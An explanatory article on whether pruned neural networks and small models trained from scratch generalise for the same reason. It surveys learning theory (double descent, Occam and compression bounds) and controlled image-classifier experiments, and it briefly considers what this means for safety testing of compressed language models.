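# Pruned Networks, Small Models and Generalisation: Whether They Share a Mechanism, and What This Means for Compressed Models Where Safety Matters

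## What pruned networks and small models are, and what a shared mechanism would mean

Pruning a neural network means removing some of its weights, usually after training and usually so that it needs less storage and computation. Weights are the adjustable numbers inside the network. Each artificial neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products and passes on a simple function of the sum. Layers of these neurons turn an image into a label or a passage of text into a guess at the next word. Networks can often lose 80 to 90% of their weights and work as well as before, and sometimes they make fewer mistakes on new data. In some conditions, building a smaller network from the start can also reduce mistakes on new data. For decades, the usual explanation was that pruning helps because fewer weights remain, which would mean the two improvements have the same cause, but more recent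 experiments give reasons to doubt that.

Training sets the weights. The algorithm starts from random values, runs the network on a set of examples, measures the error and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, over and over. The learning rate controls the size of the adjustments, and an epoch is one pass through all the examples. Training error is the error on those examples, and test error is the error on examples not used in training. A network can reach almost zero training error by memorising its examples, including any wrong labels, and still do badly on new data. This is called overfitting. A network generalises well if its test error is low.

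Capacity is the range of functions a network can fit. A network with more capacity can capture subtler patterns and can also memorise more noise. Model size, the number of non-zero weights, is the usual stand-in for capacity because it is easy to count, but it is imperfect. Jin, Carbin and colleagues (2022), in *Pruning's Effect on Generalization Through the Lens of Training and Regularization*, mention the norm of the weights (roughly, their combined magnitude) as another meaningful measure, and two networks of equal size can differ widely in norm.

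### Ways to obtain a model with few weights

Pruning starts from a larger trained network, called the parent. Unstructured pruning sets individual weights to zero, wherever they are in the network, and produces a sparse subnetwork with the same architecture as the parent. Sparsity is the share of weights removed, so at 80% sparsity one weight in five remains. Structured pruning removes whole neurons, channels, layers or attention heads (the parts of a language model that relate words to one another). Renda, Frankle and Carbin (2020), in *Comparing Rewinding and Fine-tuning in Neural Network Pruning*, note that unstructured pruning may not speed up a network on ordinary hardware until sparsity is very high, whereas structured pruning can speed it up immediately.

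Structured pruning also makes the distinction between a pruned network and a small model less clear. Once a neuron has been removed, its rows and columns in the weight matrices do nothing, and *Pruning for efficient deterministic global optimization over trained ReLU neural networks* (2026) describes how deleting them leaves an ordinary, smaller dense network. No one could tell from its shape whether it began as a large network or a small one. The two kinds of network differ in how they were produced, and therefore in the values of their weights.

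Pruned models with about the same number of non-zero weights can have very different structures. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Small LLMs*, took a language model of the Llama-3.1-8B design, with 8.0 billion weights, and cut it by a nominal half in six ways. Each resulting model has about 4.5 billion non-zero weights. One has 16 layers at full width, where the parent has 32. Another keeps all 32 layers but narrows the main internal signal from 4,096 numbers to 3,072. Two of the methods keep the parent's full dimensions and set individual weights to zero.

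A second route is distillation, which trains a smaller model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of a larger one, the teacher. The student can start from random values, but developers often prune first and distil afterwards. The French company Mistral made its current small models this way. *Ministral 3* (2026) describes how the developers pruned a parent model of 24 billion weights to 14 billion, trained the result to match the parent's output probabilities, and repeated both steps to reach 8 billion and then 3 billion. Training these smaller models took between 1 and 3 trillion tokens (pieces of words) of text, compared with 15 trillion for Llama 3 and 36 trillion for Qwen3. *Mi:dm 2.0 Korea-centric Bilingual Language Models* (2026) describes a Korean bilingual model family whose developers also shrank their model in two stages, because distillation often fails when the student is much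 smaller than its teacher.

The simplest way to make a small network is to choose a small design and train it from random starting values, without a larger parent network. Here, "small model" means a network made this way.

Quantisation belongs with these methods commercially but does something different. It stores each weight, and sometimes each internal signal, with fewer bits. Eight billion weights take 16 gigabytes at 16 bits each and 4 gigabytes at 4 bits each, and in both cases there are eight billion weights; the second version merely rounds each one to a coarser scale. Han, Tran and colleagues (2015), in *Learning both Weights and Connections for Efficient Neural Networks*, called quantisation orthogonal to pruning, meaning that engineers can apply either one or both. This makes quantisation a handy check on explanations that appeal to size. If a model's behaviour changes after quantisation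 alone, the loss of weights cannot be the reason, because the model has lost none. (A loss of capacity still could be, since coarser weights can express fewer functions.)

### Iterative magnitude pruning

Most of the experiments on pruning and generalisation in image classifiers use one family of procedures, iterative magnitude pruning. It runs as follows.

1. Train the network to completion.
2. Rank the weights by absolute value and set the smallest 20% to zero for good.
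3. Rewind the learning rate to an earlier point in its schedule and, in some versions, rewind the surviving weights to the values they had at that point.
4. Retrain the surviving weights.
5. Go back to step 2 and repeat until the network is as sparse as intended.

The 20% applies to the weights that are still there, so each round removes fewer than the one before. A toy network with 1,000 weights loses 200 in the first round and about 27 in the tenth:

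| Rounds completed | Weights left | Share left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 100% |
| 1 | 800 | 80% |
| 2 | 640 | 64% |
| 5 | 328 | 33% |
| 10 | 107 | 11% |

If each round of pruning removes 20% of the remaining weights, the share left after $n$ rounds is $0.8^n$. *One Loop, Two Gains* (2026) gives the general formula for sparsity after $n$ rounds as $1-(1-p)^n$, where $p$ is the fraction of the remaining weights removed in each round.

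Rewinding repairs a pruned network by repeating part of its original training schedule. One of the image classifiers that Renda and colleagues studied trains for 182 epochs, with a learning rate of 0.1 for the first half, then 0.01, then 0.001. Fine-tuning, the older way to repair a pruned network, continues training at a small fixed rate, typically the final 0.001. Learning-rate rewinding keeps the trained weights but returns the rate to an earlier value, which can be as high as the initial 0.1, and repeats the schedule from there. Weight rewinding does the same but also resets the weights to their earlier values. Both methods beat fine-tuning in these experiments, and learning-rate rewinding did at least as well as weight rewinding throughout.

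If every retraining lasts the full 182 epochs, a network that has gone through ten rounds has trained for 2,002 epochs, compared with 182 for its dense parent, and its learning rate has risen and fallen eleven times. This matters a good deal for the question of mechanism, because crediting the difference between the two networks to the missing weights ignores the extra training and the repeated learning-rate cycles.

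The idea of a winning ticket came from the same procedure. A winning ticket is a sparse subnetwork, with its starting weights, that can match the full network's test accuracy when trained alone for no more steps than the full network. Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, found such subnetworks by resetting the weights that remained after pruning to their values before training. The same connections did far worse when they started from new random values.

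### The size-reduction hypothesis

The size-reduction hypothesis is the claim that pruning improves generalisation because it leaves the network with fewer weights. The idea is about as old as pruning itself. LeCun, Denker and Solla (1989), in *Optimal Brain Damage*, listed better generalisation first among the improvements to expect from removing unimportant weights. Hassibi and Stork (1993), in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, made the stronger claim that networks would overfit and generalise poorly unless weights were eliminated. They added that a network with too few weights might fail to learn its training data, so they advised aiming for a size in between.

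Their method, Optimal Brain Surgeon, does not go by magnitude. It estimates how much the training error would rise if weight $w_q$ went to zero and the other weights adjusted to compensate,

$$L_q = \frac{w_q^2}{2\,[H^{-1}]_{qq}},$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the error, a description of how sharply the error curves as the weights move. The procedure deletes the weight with the smallest $L_q$, which need not be the smallest weight. On NETtalk, a network that converts English text to speech sounds, Hassibi and Stork went from 5,546 weights and a test error of 5,259 to 1,560 weights and a test error of 4,701. It is a clear improvement in a much smaller network. It also came after a round of retraining between two rounds of pruning, so the confound of extra training was there from the beginning.

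Han and colleagues applied the idea to deep learning. They pruned AlexNet, an image classifier, from 61 million weights to 6.7 million with no loss of accuracy, and two of their less heavily pruned versions did slightly better than the original. They believed that pruning had found "the right capacity of the network" and so reduced overfitting. But their own comparison with other methods is hard to explain by the number of weights alone. Making AlexNet's layers smaller gave a network with 13.8 million weights and an error of 47.2%, while the pruned network, with about half as many weights, had an error of 42.8%. Some of that gap may come from training time, since the pruned network had 173 hours of retraining on top of the original 75.

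Jin and colleagues named the hypothesis and traced it to these two groups. Han's group had not defined "capacity", so Jin's group tested a version of the claim in which capacity means the number of weights. This version is narrower than the original, and evidence against it does not rule out versions that define capacity differently.

Overfitting is still used to explain why pruning can improve a network. *Understanding Generalization, Robustness, and Interpretability in Low-Capacity Neural Networks* (2025) reports a gain from pruning small digit classifiers and suggests that the deleted weights had contributed to minor overfitting. The networks were not retrained after pruning, so longer training cannot explain the gain, but without a matched small model it is unclear whether having fewer weights does. *Domain-Aware Pruning* (2026) reports that networks with 20 to 40% of their weights removed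 matched or beat most dense methods on images from unfamiliar settings. It suggests that this happens because the procedure targets weights that serve features specific to the training settings. If this is right, which weights are removed matters at least as much as how many.

Larger networks often generalise better. Classical statistics predicts that test error falls and then rises as a model grows, but in very large networks it can fall a second time, a pattern called double descent. Modern networks are commonly in that last region, large enough to fit nearly every training example. Jin and colleagues point out that moderate pruning improves the test error of such networks, even though double descent suggests that removing weights should make it worse. Perhaps something other than the weight count produces the gain, and the repeated retraining is an obvious candidate. Or perhaps a network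 pruned to a million weights differs in kind from one built with a million, and the relation between size and test error holds only for the second.

### Three levels at which the two could be alike

A shared mechanism would be a common cause of how well pruned networks and small models generalise. For example, both might do better on new data because they have too few weights to memorise wrong labels. Researchers can look for such a cause by comparing the two at equal model size and, as far as possible, with equal training. The comparison could show similarities in their overall scores, in their effects on particular examples, or in their internal computation.

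At equal size and training, a difference in test error larger than the variation between repeated runs would be evidence against likeness. Jin and colleagues run everything three times and count a difference when the mean gap is at least one standard deviation from zero, which is a fairly lenient bar. The half-size language models made by Xu and colleagues give a hint of such a difference. After the same 50 billion tokens of retraining, their average accuracy on eight benchmarks ranged from 64.4% to 68.1%. These models share a parent, a training set and a size, so they can differ only in their shapes and in the weights each method kept. A gap of this kind means that size cannot be the only cause of the score, though it may be one of several.

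Equal scores would still say little about individual examples. Suppose two classifiers each get 100 of 1,000 test images wrong. They might fail on the same 100 images, or, if their errors were unrelated, share only about ten. A standard measure of overlap is the Jaccard index, the number of examples in both sets divided by the number in either:

$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}.$$

Identical sets score 1, and two randomly chosen tenths of a dataset score about 0.05. An overlap near chance would be strong evidence against similarity at this level. So would an overlap well above chance, if it were clearly below the overlap between two small models that differ only in their random starting values. The comparison with two small models is a fairer baseline than chance.

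Average scores can hide large differences between tasks, as released models show. *Ministral 3* reports that the 3-billion-weight descendant scored lower than its 24-billion-weight parent on a broad test of knowledge (70.7 against 81.0) and on mathematics with images (23.3 against 51.3), but higher on written mathematics (60.1 against 55.8). The descendants had further training, so pruning may not have caused the improvement. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) examines another Llama descendant that lost half its layers and then went through large-scale distillation. That model kept 49% of its parent's score on school mathematics problems and 34% on a programming test.

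The most demanding comparison is between the models' internal computations. One classifier may recognise cows by their outline and another by the grass around them. The two give the same answers, including the same errors, on photographs of cows in fields, but differ on a photograph of a cow on a beach. Without the beach photograph, a researcher has to switch off a component or alter an internal signal and see how the answers change to tell the classifiers apart. If a component does some job in the pruned network and nothing in the small model does that job in the same way, their internal computations differ, regardless of their scores.

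If two models score differently on the same test, they must answer some examples differently, so their computations must differ too. The reverse does not follow, because models with matching scores can still differ widely in their answers and in how they compute them.

The question also matters in practice because developers release pruned and distilled models, and safety tests take time and money. If size alone determined behaviour, a developer could measure the refusal rate (the share of harmful requests that a model declines) of a small model with 3 billion weights and assume the same rate for any pruned model with 3 billion. Similar overall accuracy would not justify that assumption, because a model can stay accurate but stop refusing harmful requests. If the two models behaved alike on the same examples, the developer could apply the result to requests similar to those in the test. The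 developer would have much reason to predict the response to a request that nobody had thought to try only if the models' computations were also alike.

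## What learning theory predicts about size and compressibility

The expectation that pruning should help comes from the bias-variance account of learning, which splits test error into parts. Imagine training one design many times, each time on a fresh sample of examples. The models' average prediction may still be wrong, and that error is the bias. Individual models also scatter around the average, and the size of the scatter is the variance. For squared error,

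$$\text{expected test error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance} + \text{noise},$$

where the noise is the part of the answers that no model could predict.

Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, show the trade-off between bias and variance with a simple example. They fit noisy samples of a smooth curve with a sum of $p$ polynomials of rising degree. With few polynomials, the sum cannot bend enough to follow the curve, so the bias is large. Each additional polynomial lowers the bias but raises the variance, because the sum can fit more of the noise. As $p$ increases, test error falls and then rises, forming a U-shaped curve.

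On this account, a network that has memorised its training examples is on the right-hand side of the U-shaped error curve. Removing weights moves it left, so moderate pruning should lower test error and heavy pruning should raise it. Hassibi and Stork's advice to aim for an intermediate size is consistent with this prediction.

### Double descent

The U is only part of the curve. *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (Belkin, Hsu and colleagues, 2018) reports that test error fell again when models kept growing after they had fitted every training example. The clearest case is a two-layer network trained on 10,000 images of handwritten digits. Its first layer stays at its random initial values, and training sets only the second. Test error followed the U at first, then peaked at 10,000 second-layer weights, the smallest number that could fit all the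 examples. At that size the model had no predictive ability. With more weights, its error fell below the lowest point of the U.

A toy case shows how extra weights can help. Suppose the true relationship is $y = x_1$, and the only training example has $x_1 = 0.1$ and, because of noise, $y = 0.6$. A model with one weight can fit the example only by setting $w_1 = 6$, when the right value is 1. Now suppose there is a second input, unrelated to $y$, that happens to equal 1 in this example. Many pairs of weights fit perfectly, and the pair with the smallest norm is about $w_1 = 0.06$ and $w_2 = 0.59$. On new data with independent inputs of mean zero and variance 1, the expected squared error (leaving out noise in the new answers) falls from 25 to about 1.2. Both models predict poorly, but the larger one has a much smaller error because its second weight can fit the noise without becoming large.

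This explanation depends on training finding a fit with a small norm. Lavie and colleagues note that in linear regression, gradient descent from zero weights finds the smallest-norm fit. A similar tendency in neural networks is a conjecture.

Belkin and colleagues also found the peak in ordinary two-layer networks. With 4,000 images and ten classes, the peak came at about 40,000 weights, which is the number of examples times the number of classes. Their design reaches that count with about 50 hidden neurons. A version with 500 hidden neurons has about 397,500 weights, and pruning it to 90% sparsity would leave about 39,750. Networks often withstand that much pruning, even though 39,750 weights would be close to the worst possible size if the weight count alone determined test error.

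This curve comes from separately trained networks and may not apply to pruned ones. Magnitude pruning deletes the smallest weights, which contribute least to the norm, so a pruned network may keep its parent's smooth function at a size where training a small model would not produce one. This guess is consistent with the theory but needs experiments. Some researchers have instead looked for a second peak along the sparsity axis, a phenomenon called sparse double descent. *Quantifying lottery tickets under label noise*, by Arora, Irto and colleagues, uses it to characterise pruned models.

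Hubinger (2019), in *Understanding "Deep Double Descent"*, summarises experiments in which Nakkiran and colleagues found double descent in modern image classifiers and translation models. With model size fixed, test error could also rise and then fall during training. More data could even make a model worse, because a larger training set needs a larger model to fit it, which can move the peak in test error to the size of the model in use. *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (2019) examines the same effect in a linear model.

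To cover all these cases, Nakkiran and colleagues replaced the weight count with effective model complexity, roughly the largest number of examples that a given training procedure can fit almost perfectly. The peak comes where this number is close to the number of training examples. Iterative magnitude pruning should lower effective complexity by removing weights, but raise it by adding many epochs. Double descent therefore gives no firm prediction for the procedure as a whole, even when the exact number of remaining weights is known.

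### How far the peak matters in practice

The peak is largest in somewhat artificial conditions. The curves that *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning (2024)* reproduces come from classifiers trained for up to 4,000 epochs with 15% of the training labels deliberately wrong. *On The State of Data In Computer Vision (2021)* reports that label noise makes the effect most prominent and that early stopping (ending training before the model has fitted all the training data) weakens it. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable (2025)* suggests that precautions like early stopping may explain why double descent generally does not appear when researchers compare language models of different sizes.

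A network also needs more weights to reach the peak on a larger dataset. Belkin and colleagues estimate that a classifier for ImageNet, a collection of about a million images in a thousand classes, might need a billion weights to fit every label. AlexNet has 61 million, which by that estimate puts it in the classical region, where pruning can help by reducing overfitting. The slight gains that Han's group saw are therefore unsurprising. This does not explain the gains that Jin and colleagues discuss, which occur past the peak, where double descent predicts that pruning does harm.

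*Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression* (Cheng and Spiegel, 2026) also casts doubt on size as the direct cause of the peak. Cheng and Spiegel trained five-layer image classifiers of many widths after replacing every training label with a random one. With ten classes and nothing to learn, a model does best by giving each class a probability of 0.1, which produces a test loss of 2.303. Near the peak, ordinary training gave an average loss of 8.659 because the networks had learned to make confident predictions from random labels. When Cheng and Spiegel instead sampled networks of the same width using a noisy form of training that favours small weights, then averaged their predicted probabilities, the loss was 2.303.

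The width is the same in both cases, so the number of weights alone cannot explain the peak. Much of the peak seems to come from relying on a single fitted network. But when Cheng and Spiegel averaged 16 ordinarily trained networks, the loss still rose between the two widths they compared, so averaging may not be enough, and the preference for small weights may matter too.

### A conjecture about winning tickets

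Hubinger suggests that winning tickets, the well-initialised subnetworks described earlier, may help explain double descent. He guesses that at the peak in test error, training must use the whole network to fit the data, which hurts generalisation. Past the peak, it does not need the full capacity, so it can concentrate on the winning tickets and ignore the other weights. He calls this "just speculation". If he were right, pruning would uncover a subnetwork that the trained model already relied on, and deleting the other weights would not necessarily improve the model. A small model trained from scratch would have fewer candidate subnetworks.

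The conjecture holds only if winning tickets keep working inside a larger network. *The Puzzling Success of Overparameterization*, by Martinelli, Brea and Gerstner (2026), tested this on a task that four hidden neurons can solve exactly. They collected starting values from which a four-neuron network succeeded, added one neuron with random starting values and trained all five. Only about 65% of these runs succeeded. In a larger image classifier, they restored some pruned connections with values chosen to oppose the ticket's first training step, and accuracy fell.

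So a winning ticket's success depends partly on the rest of the network. This weakens Hubinger's guess but doesn't refute it, because his guess is about which of many good fits training reaches, and the four-neuron experiment only tested whether training reaches a good fit at all.

### The Occam bound

Another branch of theory measures a model by the number of bits needed to write it down. Suppose that, before seeing any data, someone fixes a code that gives each possible model $f$ its own string of $b(f)$ bits, with no string forming the beginning of another. Any such code satisfies Kraft's inequality:

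$$\sum_f 2^{-b(f)} \le 1.$$

Now take one model, chosen without looking at the data. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that its test error exceeds its error on $n$ independent training examples by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most $e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. Training does look at the data, so a useful guarantee has to hold for every model at once. To get one, allow each model a failure probability of $\delta\,2^{-b(f)}$. Short descriptions get large allowances and long ones get tiny allowances, and by Kraft's inequality they add up to at most $\delta$. Setting $e^{-2n\varepsilon^2} = \delta\,2^{-b}$ and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives the Occam bound. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every model in the code satisfies

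$$\text{test error} \le \text{training error} + \sqrt{\frac{b\ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

With $n = 50{,}000$ examples and $\delta = 0.05$, a 5,000-bit description puts the error bound about 0.19 above the training error, so a model with a description of that length that fits its training data perfectly should get at least 81% of new examples right. A 1,000,000-bit description puts the bound 2.6 above the training error, which makes it useless because no error rate can exceed 1. Even for a model with no training error, the bound becomes useless at about 144,000 bits.

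Writing down 50,000 arbitrary labels from ten classes takes about 166,000 bits. A model described in 5,000 bits is too small to memorise such a list, so if it fits the data, it has probably learned a real pattern.

### Equal numbers of weights, unequal descriptions

The bound depends on bits, and two models with equally many weights can need very different numbers of them. Take a small dense model with 100,000 weights, stored at 4 bits each. If the code already specifies the architecture, the description takes 400,000 bits. Now take a sparse subnetwork that also has 100,000 weights, scattered among 1,000,000 positions. Its weights cost the same 400,000 bits, but the description must also record which positions they occupy. The number of possible sets of positions is $\binom{1{,}000{,}000}{100{,}000}$, and picking out one of them takes

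$$\log_2\binom{1{,}000{,}000}{100{,}000} \approx 469{,}000 \text{ bits}.$$

Recording the positions of the sparse subnetwork's weights takes more bits than recording their values. Together they take about 869,000 bits, as many as a dense model with 217,000 weights. To fit in 400,000 bits, the subnetwork could keep only about 39,700 weights.

| Model, at 4 bits a weight | Bits | Added error, 50,000 examples | Added error, 10 million examples |
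|---|---|---|---|
| Small dense model, 100,000 weights | 400,000 | 1.67 (empty) | 0.12 |
| Sparse subnetwork, 100,000 of 1,000,000 weights | 869,000 | 2.45 (empty) | 0.17 |
| Dense parent, 1,000,000 weights | 4,000,000 | 5.27 (empty) | 0.37 |

How many extra bits the positions need depends on how the pruning chose them. If a random pattern was fixed before anyone saw the data, the code can include it and the positions add no bits. Structured pruning adds very few. For example, recording which 16 of 32 layers remain takes about 30 bits. Magnitude pruning does need extra bits, because it chooses positions by looking at trained weights, which makes the choice part of what the network has learned from the data.

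### Bounds from compression

Pruning and quantisation are natural ways to find a short description of a network. One trains the network, prunes it, rounds the remaining weights, then counts the bits and measures the compressed network's training error. *Stronger generalization bounds for deep nets via a compression approach* (Arora, Ge and colleagues, 2018) made the case for this approach. *Generalization Bounds for Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity* (Nong and Ledent, 2026) reports that several techniques, including compression, have since produced non-vacuous bounds for practical architectures.

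A network with more weights can have a shorter description. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different (2025)* cites bounds by Lotfi and colleagues that follow double descent. Past the peak, larger models reach similar training error but can be more compressible. A theory based on compressibility can therefore favour both large models and heavily pruned ones, which a theory based on weight count cannot.

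The bound does not show that pruning improves generalisation by making the network simpler. If a pruned network gives the same answers as its parent on every input, its short description also describes the parent's behaviour, so the bound covers both. In that case the parent was already simple, and deleting its weights revealed this without changing the test error. If the pruned network does better than its parent, the bound does not explain the difference either, because the bound can fall whether the actual error rises or falls.

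Such bounds require far more compression of language models than ordinary quantisation provides. An 8-billion-weight model at 4 bits a weight takes 32 billion bits. Words in the same document depend on one another, so the safer choice for $n$ is the number of documents, and keeping the added error to 0.19 would require about 300 billion of them. A much shorter description might include the random starting weights in the code and record only a simple change to them. The Occam bound also requires an error measure with a fixed upper limit, which perplexity does not have, so anyone applying the bound to a language model must first cap or replace that measure.

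### Why typical large networks can generalise

A similar argument applies to large, uncompressed networks. If a narrow network could compute the right answers, then a wide network drawn at random from all those that fit the training data will typically generalise.

To see why, draw a wide network's weights at random, check whether the network fits all $n$ examples, and if not, draw again. Let $p$ be the chance that one draw computes the right answer on every input. The process will then probably stop within a small multiple of $1/p$ draws. A network with test error above $\varepsilon$ fits all the examples by luck with probability at most $e^{-\varepsilon n}$. Luck has only about $1/p$ chances to strike, so the accepted network's test error is probably no more than about

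$$\frac{\ln(1/p)}{n}.$$

The error bound depends on how small $p$ is. Suppose the right answers come from a network with 100 inputs, 10 hidden neurons and one output, whose weights each take one of 16 values, including zero. Its 1,010 weights take 4,040 bits to specify. A wide network with 1,000 hidden neurons gives the same answers if 10 of its neurons have those weights and the other 990 have outgoing weights of zero, which fixes another 3,960 bits. So $p$ is at least $2^{-8000}$. With 50,000 examples, the error is therefore at most about 0.11, even though the wide network's 101,000 weights take 404,000 bits to write down.

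The argument assumes correct labels and solutions drawn at random, whereas real training uses gradient descent, which may tend towards different solutions. It shows that a large network can generalise like a small one without having any weights removed, but not that the narrow network exists as a removable part of the trained one, or that pruning would find it.

### Compressing a network without changing what it learns

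*A universal compression theory for lottery ticket hypothesis and neural scaling laws* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2025, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations) proves a stronger result about one kind of compression. Swapping two hidden neurons, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves a network's output unchanged. When a layer is very wide, many neurons must have nearly the same weights, and a few of them can replace the rest.

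The method finds a cluster of similar neurons and keeps a subset without changing their weights. It then gives each remaining neuron a multiplier, chosen to preserve the cluster's average weights, the average products of pairs of weights, and so on up to products of $k$ weights. A layer of width $d$ can shrink to a size of order $(\log d)^m$, where $m$ is the number of weights attached to each neuron, with an error that goes to zero as $d$ grows. If the layer is compressed before training and the training rule accounts for the multipliers, the compressed layer also learns as the original would have.

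The theorem has conditions:

- The output after training must be a smooth function of the starting weights, of a form that does not depend on the width.
- The starting weights must stay within a fixed limit.
- The training rule must treat all neurons in the layer alike.
- The rate is proved for a single layer, and how far the layers of a deep network can shrink remains open.

In a small experiment, Wang and colleagues compressed a 10,000-neuron layer to 1,000 and trained both networks to learn a function of two inputs. The networks' predictions were nearly identical throughout training, even though they used a non-smooth activation that the theorem does not cover. But two inputs is an easy case, because the method needs far more neurons as $m$ grows. To preserve averages of products of up to $k$ weights, it can remove neurons only from clusters of more than $\binom{m+k}{k}$. For $k = 5$,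 this threshold rises from 126 at $m = 4$ to about 8.5 trillion at $m = 1{,}000$. Wang and colleagues hope that real data have enough hidden structure to avoid this growth, and they present the theorem as a proof of concept.

The result fits poorly with the size-reduction hypothesis because the compressed network generalises only as well as its parent, up to a vanishing error, so having fewer neurons brings no improvement. The compressed network resembles its parent because of carefully chosen starting weights and multipliers, which a small model with random starting values would lack. The method also differs from pruning in the usual sense, since the multipliers change the weights that remain.

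### Bounds for sparse connections

Nong and Ledent come closer to the size-reduction hypothesis. For a network with $L$ layers and $N$ training examples, they show that the gap between test and training error is at most of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{L}{N}\times(\text{number of non-zero weights})},$$

leaving out smaller terms, constants and logarithms. Removing 90% of the weights lowers this expression by a factor of about 3.2. A pruned network and a small model with equal depth and equal numbers of non-zero weights get the same value. The cost of recording positions has not gone away. It is logarithmic for each remaining weight, and the formula leaves logarithms out.

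The bounds are also too large to guarantee much. For a five-layer network with 100,000 non-zero weights, trained on 50,000 examples, the bound is 3.2 even before the constants are included. Nong and Ledent found their bounds much tighter than those from ordinary weight counting on small image classifiers trained to have many weights near zero, but they acknowledge that the bounds still guarantee nothing for large, deep networks.

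Liang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Does Sparse Connectivity Improve Generalization?*, show that the arrangement of connections can matter even when their number is fixed. They study two-layer networks in which each neuron sees only a small patch of the input, as in an image classifier. The designer sets this pattern in advance, so the results do not concern pruning directly. They consider only solutions that gradient descent can settle on at a given learning rate, which excludes those where the error curves too sharply. For inputs spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere, small patches give a generalisation bound that shrinks roughly as $n^{-1/6}$, where $n$ is the number of training examples, so halving the bound takes about 64 times as much data. The guarantees for fully connected networks become uninformative in the same setting.

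In one example, Liang and colleagues pad each of three numbers with two zeros, making an input of nine values. If each patch covers three neighbouring positions, it contains one number and two zeros. If each patch takes every third position instead, it can contain all three numbers. Only the first design confines each neuron's learning to a single direction, but both have the same number of connections, so counting them would not reveal this difference. Liang and colleagues also prove that for some datasets a sparsely connected network can fit every training example without learning anything that generalises. This happens when each example has a patch that one neuron can separate from all the others.

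### What an upper limit leaves open

Suppose a pruned network and a small model both have descriptions of 5,000 bits and no training error on 50,000 examples. The Occam bound limits the true error of each to 0.19. Within that limit, one might have a true error of 0.02 and the other 0.15. Even if their error rates were equal, they could make mistakes on different examples. The derivation does not depend on how either model computes its answers, so the bound cannot show whether they generalise for the same reason.

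The bound also covers only the average error on new examples from the same source as the training data. If one request in a thousand is harmful, a compressed language model could stop refusing harmful requests altogether, add only 0.001 to its error rate, and stay far below a limit of 0.19.

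## Controlled experiments on image classifiers

Between 2018 and 2022, several groups ran experiments on image classifiers. Some experiments separated the two steps of iterative magnitude pruning, removing weights and repeating the training. Others kept the number of weights fixed and changed something else. The networks were tiny by present standards, so the groups could train them dozens of times.

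Most of the experiments use four collections of labelled images. MNIST holds handwritten digits. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 each hold 60,000 small colour photographs, in 10 and 100 classes. ImageNet is the much larger collection described earlier. The classifiers are LeNet, a small network for digits, and two families of deeper networks, VGG and ResNet. The number in a VGG or ResNet network's name is its number of layers, so ResNet-20 has 20.

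### Retraining and removal, one at a time

Jin and colleagues pruned five classifiers with learning-rate rewinding and compared the results with two controls. The first is a dense network that keeps all its weights and trains for as many steps as the pruned one, on the same learning-rate schedule. The second is a series of small dense networks, each 80% as wide as the one before, trained from random starting values for the standard time with no retraining.

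On the standard datasets, the best model from each procedure had these test errors, in per cent:

| Network and dataset | Dense parent | Pruned | Retraining only | Narrowing only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 2.1 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 8.2 | 7.7 | 7.6 | 8.4 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 6.6 | 5.9 | 6.0 | 6.7 |
| ResNet-32, CIFAR-100 | 30.3 | 29.9 | 29.0 | 30.4 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | – | 23.4 | 23.4 | 23.9 |

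Retraining alone matched or beat pruning on all five. For VGG-16, the pruned network's error was indistinguishable from that of a dense network trained for equally long, provided more than 1% of the weights remained. Narrowing alone did worse than pruning on four of the five, and on both CIFAR datasets it did not improve on the full-width parent.

These results are strong evidence against the size-reduction hypothesis on clean data. The gain appears with extra training even when no weights are removed, and it is mostly absent when weights are removed without the extra training. The first control does not show which part of the retraining helps, because it adds epochs and learning-rate cycles together.

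In one exception, weight rewinding, which also resets the surviving weights to their early values, brought LeNet's error on MNIST down to 1.5%, and training the dense network for longer never matched that. Jin and colleagues conjecture that pruning matters more here because nothing else in LeNet's training discourages overfitting, though they did not test this. The exception fits the 2025 result mentioned earlier, in which small digit classifiers improved after pruning without any retraining.

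### What happens when labels are wrong

Even the standard datasets contain some wrong labels. One of the MNIST images that Jin and colleagues reproduce shows a 5 with the label 3. To study the effect of such errors, they added more, picking a share of the training images at random and giving each a wrong label, also at random. VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 shows the effect most clearly (test errors in per cent):

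| Share of labels made wrong | Dense parent | Pruned | Retraining only | Narrowing only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.6 | 5.9 | 6.0 | 6.7 |
| 15% | 17.5 | 12.5 | 16.0 | 14.3 |
| 30% | 31.5 | 15.5 | 28.2 | 17.4 |
| 60% | 62.7 | 25.3 | 59.5 | 26.8 |

Jin and colleagues report gains from pruning of 5.2, 16.1 and 34.6 percentage points at 15, 30 and 60% label noise, although the error rates in their tables imply a gain of about 37 points at 60% noise. At 30% noise, retraining alone recovers about 3 of the 16 points and narrowing alone recovers about 14, which reverses the earlier ranking of the two controls.

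Across 13 combinations of network, dataset and noise level, retraining alone did worse than pruning on nine. Narrowing alone was never more than 2.1 points worse than pruning, and on LeNet with 10 or 15% noise it was better. (For ImageNet with noise, the text of the paper has pruning slightly ahead of narrowing and a table has it behind, so that case settles little.)

The training loss helps to explain the change. The loss on one example is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the example's label, so an average loss converts back into a typical probability. With 15% label noise, the dense VGG-16 had memorised the wrong labels, giving them a typical probability of 94%. After pruning to the best sparsity, that probability was about 4%, while the probability of the correct labels fell only from 97% to 73%.

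Other networks had memorised less to begin with, and they also gained less from pruning. At 15% noise:

| Network | Probability the dense parent gives to wrong labels | Fall in test error from pruning |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 94% | 5.0 points |
| LeNet, MNIST | 55% | 3.4 |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 7% | 0.6 |
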